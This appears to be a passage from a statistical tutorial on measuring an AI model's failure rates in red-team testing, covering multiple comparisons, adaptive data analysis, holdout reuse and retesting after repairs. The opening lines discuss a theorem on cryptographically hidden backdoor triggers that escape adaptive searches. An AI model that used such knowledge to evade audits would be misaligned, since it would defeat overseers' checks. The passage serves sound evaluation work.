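Srivastava's bound for adaptive searches is much weaker, since it has $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$. To show that triggers can be common in use and still escape an adaptive search, Srivastava has to assume that someone hid them with cryptography. So the theorem doesn't rule out that a good search would find an ordinary weakness, such as a neglected dialect.

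Kaur also compared two public red-team benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary traffic. They may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

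The most direct way to link the tests to real use is to draw the random sample from recent real conversations in the group. $W$ is then 1 for the period the sample covers, provided that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as in real use. $W$ can differ from 1 as soon as use changes, for example when a new way to bypass the safeguards spreads online.

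## Reusing the data to find groups or retrain the model

A team can draw every test independently and still adapt afterwards. It may use the results to find the worst group, or train the model on the failures and then report its error rate on the same tests. In both cases, the results helped determine which group or model the claim is about, so the ordinary confidence intervals no longer apply.

### Groups that look bad by chance

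Suppose a team sorts 20,000 independent tests into 1,000 separate groups of 20, by topic for example, and the assistant's true error rate is 5% in every group. Each group has a 1.6% chance of four or more errors, so about 16 groups will have an observed error rate of at least 20%. The ordinary 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 4 errors in 20 tests is 5.7% to 43.7%, which excludes the true rate. If the team ran 20 new tests in each of these 16 groups, it would find an average of about one error per group.

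Group C's 4 errors in 40 tests could have the same explanation. If the team had split its 2,240 tests into 56 groups of 40 by a property unrelated to errors, it could expect two or three groups to have at least four errors. So the 10% error rate is evidence about language C only if the team decided to divide the tests by language before seeing the results.

### Fixing the list, paying for the search or testing again

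The easiest remedy is to name the groups in advance. If the team had written down one suspect topic before testing, 4 errors in 20 tests would be enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the error rate on that topic is above 5%. But a team that tests only the groups it already suspects will not discover new ones.

A team that wants to search for groups can apply a union bound to the whole family of groups. With 1,000 groups, each gets an allowance of 0.005%, and the team needs at least 7 errors in 20 tests of a group to conclude that the group's error rate is above 5%. A group with a true rate of 20% has only a 9% chance of producing that many. The family must include every group the team would have been willing to report, not just the ones in the final table.

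Accepting a few false alarms makes it easier to flag groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) limits the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. With a 10% limit, a group with six errors can be flagged if at least three others do as badly. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, used this kind of control on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They checked 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. To certify that a group is *safe*, they use bounds that hold for all groups at once, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. Both guarantees, and the one in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), hold only in large samples, so they offer little protection to groups of 20.

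The other remedy is to confirm the finding on fresh tests. Suppose the team suspects that a group's error rate is 20% and wants to show that the rate is above 5%. With 27 new tests, it needs at least four errors and has an 82% chance of finding them if the suspicion is right. With 38 tests, it needs five, and the chance rises to 90%. The number of groups in the original search no longer matters. But if the team follows up all 16 suspects, it has to divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among them. It then needs 56 tests per group (896 in total) for an 80% chance of confirming each group whose true rate is 20%. The team should also estimate the rate from the new tests alone.

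Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured what is lost by confirming findings on separate data when data are scarce. Their procedure searches one half of the data for question properties associated with errors. It sets its threshold by randomly shuffling the properties to see what differences arise by chance, then checks the properties it selects on the other half. In one audit of 115 questions with 41 candidate properties, they shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. The first stage still selected at least one property 23.0% of the time, and the check on the second half reduced this to 8.5%.

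The check also rejected most real patterns. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, a true difference of 15 percentage points survived both stages less than 10% of the time. A difference had to reach 36 to 47 points, depending on the design, to be confirmed in about 80% of simulations. So Repantis and colleagues say that finding no pattern on two public benchmarks doesn't rule out moderate differences.

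### Asking one question after another

A search often takes several steps. For example, a team might see that long prompts fail more often, then check long prompts in Swahili, and then check long Swahili prompts that mention money. Computer scientists call this adaptive data analysis. In their standard model, an analyst asks for a series of averages over $n$ independent data points, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. The aim is for every answer to be close to the true population average.

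An example adapted from Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, shows how quickly exact answers can mislead. Suppose 2,000 tests have a true error rate of 5%, and each prompt has 100 yes-or-no properties assigned by coin flips. The analyst asks for the error rate with and without each property, and calls a property suspicious if the rate is higher with it. The analyst then asks for the error rate among prompts that have more than half of the suspicious properties. These prompts make up about half of the tests and have an error rate of about 7%, compared with 3% for the rest. On new tests, both groups would show 5%. The gap appears because each suspicious property was slightly more common among the failures by chance, and selecting prompts with many of these properties combines the small chance differences into a large one.

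This also happens in machine-learning competitions, as Dwork and colleagues point out. Entrants get a score each time they submit a model, and the scores on the reused test set are often noticeably better than those on a final test set that nobody has used before.

Smith's survey gives the following rates for $k$ questions, ignoring constant factors:

| How the analyst gets answers | Growth of the largest error |
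|---|---|
| Exact answers, questions fixed in advance | $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ |
| Exact answers, adaptive questions | at least $\sqrt{k/n}$ |
| A separate part of the data for each question | $\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$ |
| Answers with random noise added | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ |

To keep the error constant over $k$ questions, giving exact answers or splitting the data takes at least $k$ times as much data, while adding noise takes only about $\sqrt k$ times as much. The number of *rounds* can matter more than the number of questions. If the questions come in $r$ batches, and each batch depends only on answers to earlier ones, another method has an error of about $\sqrt{r\ln k/n}$. A search through 1,000 groups followed by one more batch has only two rounds. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) aims to work out an upper limit on the number of rounds from the analyst's code before it runs.

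### Why noise helps

Differential privacy, a condition invented to protect individuals in databases, helps explain why less accurate answers lead to more accurate conclusions. A method of answering is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing any one data point changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The analyst sees only the answers, so the same limit applies to the probability of the analyst choosing any particular next question.

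Let $q$ be that question, with $q(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each test $x$. Take one test $X_i$ from the sample and a new test $X'$ from the same distribution. If we had swapped them before the analysis began, $X_i$ would have been the new test, and the swap can change the probability of each possible question only by a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$E[q(X_i)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,E[q(X')].$$

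The left side is the expected average on the sample, and the right side involves the expected average on new tests. Since $q$ is at most 1, the sample average exceeds the average on new tests by at most $e^\varepsilon-1$ in expectation, or about 5 percentage points when $\varepsilon=0.05$. Dwork and colleagues proved the harder result that the gap is small with high probability. One of their proofs uses McDiarmid's inequality to show that the chance of a given output hardly varies from one sample to another.

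The growth rate follows from a trade-off. If every answer carries noise of size $\sigma$, the total $\varepsilon$ after $k$ answers is roughly $\sqrt k/(n\sigma)$, because one test can change each average by only $1/n$. The total error is then about

$$\sigma+\frac{\sqrt k}{n\sigma},$$

which is smallest when $\sigma=k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$.

No method can do much better in general. Smith reports that, for every method of answering, some distribution and some analyst force an error of at least about $\sqrt k/n$. For methods whose answers stay close to the sample as well as the population, the lower bound is $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, which matches the noisy method's error. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, report that, for a fixed accuracy, efficient noisy methods can answer about $n^2$ questions, and no method can answer many more without special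 assumptions. They also prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any method without randomness into an error above 10 points within about $n\ln n$ questions.

### Noise against splitting with 2,240 tests

With 2,240 tests, $n^2$ is about five million questions, more than a red team is likely to ask, but the practical limit may be lower because these counts leave out constant factors. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for Gaussian noise with all the constants included. The table compares it with simpler methods, whose figures come from Hoeffding's inequality. Each figure is a half-width in percentage points that covers all the questions at once with 95% confidence.

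| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Adaptive, yes-or-no answers only | 4.9 | 12.8 |
| Adaptive, answers rounded to the nearest 2 points | 10.3 | 30.6 |
| Adaptive, a separate part of the data for each question | 11.6 | 43 |
| Adaptive, noisy answers | 32 | 60 |

Splitting the data works better than adding noise in both columns. By the same formula, a team that wants a half-width of 10 points would need to ask about 300 questions of roughly 145,000 tests before noise became the better choice. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, likewise say that privacy-based guarantees are better only when the dataset is "quite huge". They proved guarantees that tighten when the variance is low, as it is for rare errors.

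The yes-or-no row uses a much simpler idea from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). If the analyst hears only "yes" or "no", there are two possible second questions, four possible third questions, and 1,023 possible questions over ten steps. A union bound over all 1,023 covers whichever ten the analyst asks. Once the last question is chosen, the team can publish the exact figures, since nobody will use them to choose another question. Rounded answers work the same way but have more possible values.

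So the part of the theory that helps a red team is the advice to reveal less. The figures in the table are for shares of all 2,240 tests, so they would again be 56 times as large for group C's error rate. For small groups, it is better to combine the same counting argument with the exact binomial limit. If an analyst finds a group through ten yes-or-no questions, and all 40 of its tests passed, the upper limit on its error rate is 22%. That limit would be 7.2% for a group named in advance, and 73% if the analyst had split the 40 tests into ten parts.

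Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a reusable holdout for analysts who want more than a yes or no. The analyst explores one part of the data freely and can consult the other part, the holdout, only through a program. If the two parts roughly agree on a question, the program confirms this; otherwise it gives an answer with noise added. Agreement reveals very little about the holdout, so it becomes less reliable mainly when the analyst's findings are flukes.

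*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) developed this into a method called Guess and Check. Any procedure may propose an answer with a half-width, and the method checks both against the holdout. The guarantee holds however the analyst behaves, but the width depends on how many checks fail. On one plausible sequence of questions, in which adaptive ones became rarer over time, the method did better than both splitting and rounding from about 2,000 tests upwards. It might therefore suit the pooled data in the running example, but not a group of 40.

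All of these results assume that the original tests were independent. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that much less is understood about correlated data. A team that chose its tests adaptively and then searched the results adaptively can't use the half-widths in the table.

### After a repair

Once developers have trained a model or filter on the failures, its error rate on those tests no longer estimates its error rate on new ones. In the extreme case, a filter blocks the exact wording of the 76 prompts that failed, and the observed error rate drops from 3.4% to zero. But if language C's list has 5,000 equally likely prompts, blocking the four that failed in testing lowers its fixed group rate by at most 0.08 percentage points.

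Retesting only the failures can make a useless repair look effective. Suppose every prompt in group C has a 10% chance of failing on each try. If the team reruns the four failed prompts on the unchanged assistant, there is a 66% chance that all four pass.

A test set also loses its value if developers repeatedly adjust the model until it passes. For a team that expects several repairs, a safe schedule runs as follows:

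1. Search for failures by any method, and train the model or filter on whatever turns up.
2. Freeze the new version, including its filters and settings.
3. Draw fresh random prompts from each group's list, run them once, and compute an upper limit using this round's share of the error allowance.
4. If the limit is low enough, stop. Otherwise, add the used prompts to the search material and start again with new ones.

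The team has to divide the allowance even though each round uses new prompts, because every round gives an unsafe version another chance to pass by luck. If five versions all have an error rate of exactly 5%, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

With five planned rounds and an equal split, each round's allowance is 1%, and showing that one group's error rate is below 5% takes 90 tests without an error. A version with a true rate of 1% would still fail that requirement 60% of the time. With 198 tests, the team can allow up to three errors, and the same version would pass 86% of the time. If the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, the team can halve the allowance each round, starting at 2.5%. The first five rounds then need 72, 86, 99, 113 and 126 tests without an error. To cover three groups at once with five planned rounds, each group needs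 112 tests without an error per round.

### Keeping one test set hidden

Fresh prompts in every round are expensive, especially if experts grade the answers. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) instead studied testing each new version on the same hidden data. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to let makers of medical software update their products. In their setup, the developer learns only whether each version was approved. Over $T$ versions there are $2^T-1$ possible tests, so the simplest correction divides the allowance by that number.

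The correction can be much smaller if the team stops at the first approval. The developer then reaches round four only by hearing "not approved" three times, so there is just one possible version per round, and the allowance is divided by five instead of 31. The table shows how many tests the team must prepare to show that one group's rate is below 5%, if it uses all five rounds and requires a clean record:

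| Schedule | Clean tests per round | Tests to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts every round | 90 | 450 |
| One hidden set, stopping at the first approval | 90 | 90 |
| One hidden set, continuing after approvals | 126 | 126 |

Feng and colleagues improve on the last row by passing each approved version's allowance on to later ones, and by using the fact that successive versions make similar errors. In their experiments, their method approved substantially more good versions than the simple correction did.

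The saving depends on developers never seeing which hidden prompts failed, so they can't learn from those failures. One leaked example breaks the guarantee. A red team that exists to find and fix failures will usually need fresh prompts, though it could keep a small hidden set for the release decision.

Outsiders can also search for these groups. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose paying people who submit both a group on which a model does badly and a better model for that group. The organisers check the claim on a holdout, and if it passes, the system uses the new model for that group. Each accepted repair lowers the overall error rate by the group's share of the tests times the drop in the group's error rate. If every repair must lower the overall rate by at least one point, a system that starts at 3.4% can accept no more than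 three, which also limits how much information leaks from the holdout. But this rule can exclude repairs for small groups. Group C makes up 1.8% of the tests, so even a repair that removed all its errors would lower the overall rate by only about 0.2 points.

In a bias bounty, a repair for one group leaves everyone else's answers unchanged, but retraining a language model can change its answers in every group. Developers therefore need to retest every group, not just the repaired one. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated way to look for such changes, but warns that the method may miss rare or adversarial failures because it examines typical answers. If the developers retrain the assistant to fix language C, the old intervals for languages A and B describe a model that is no longer in use.
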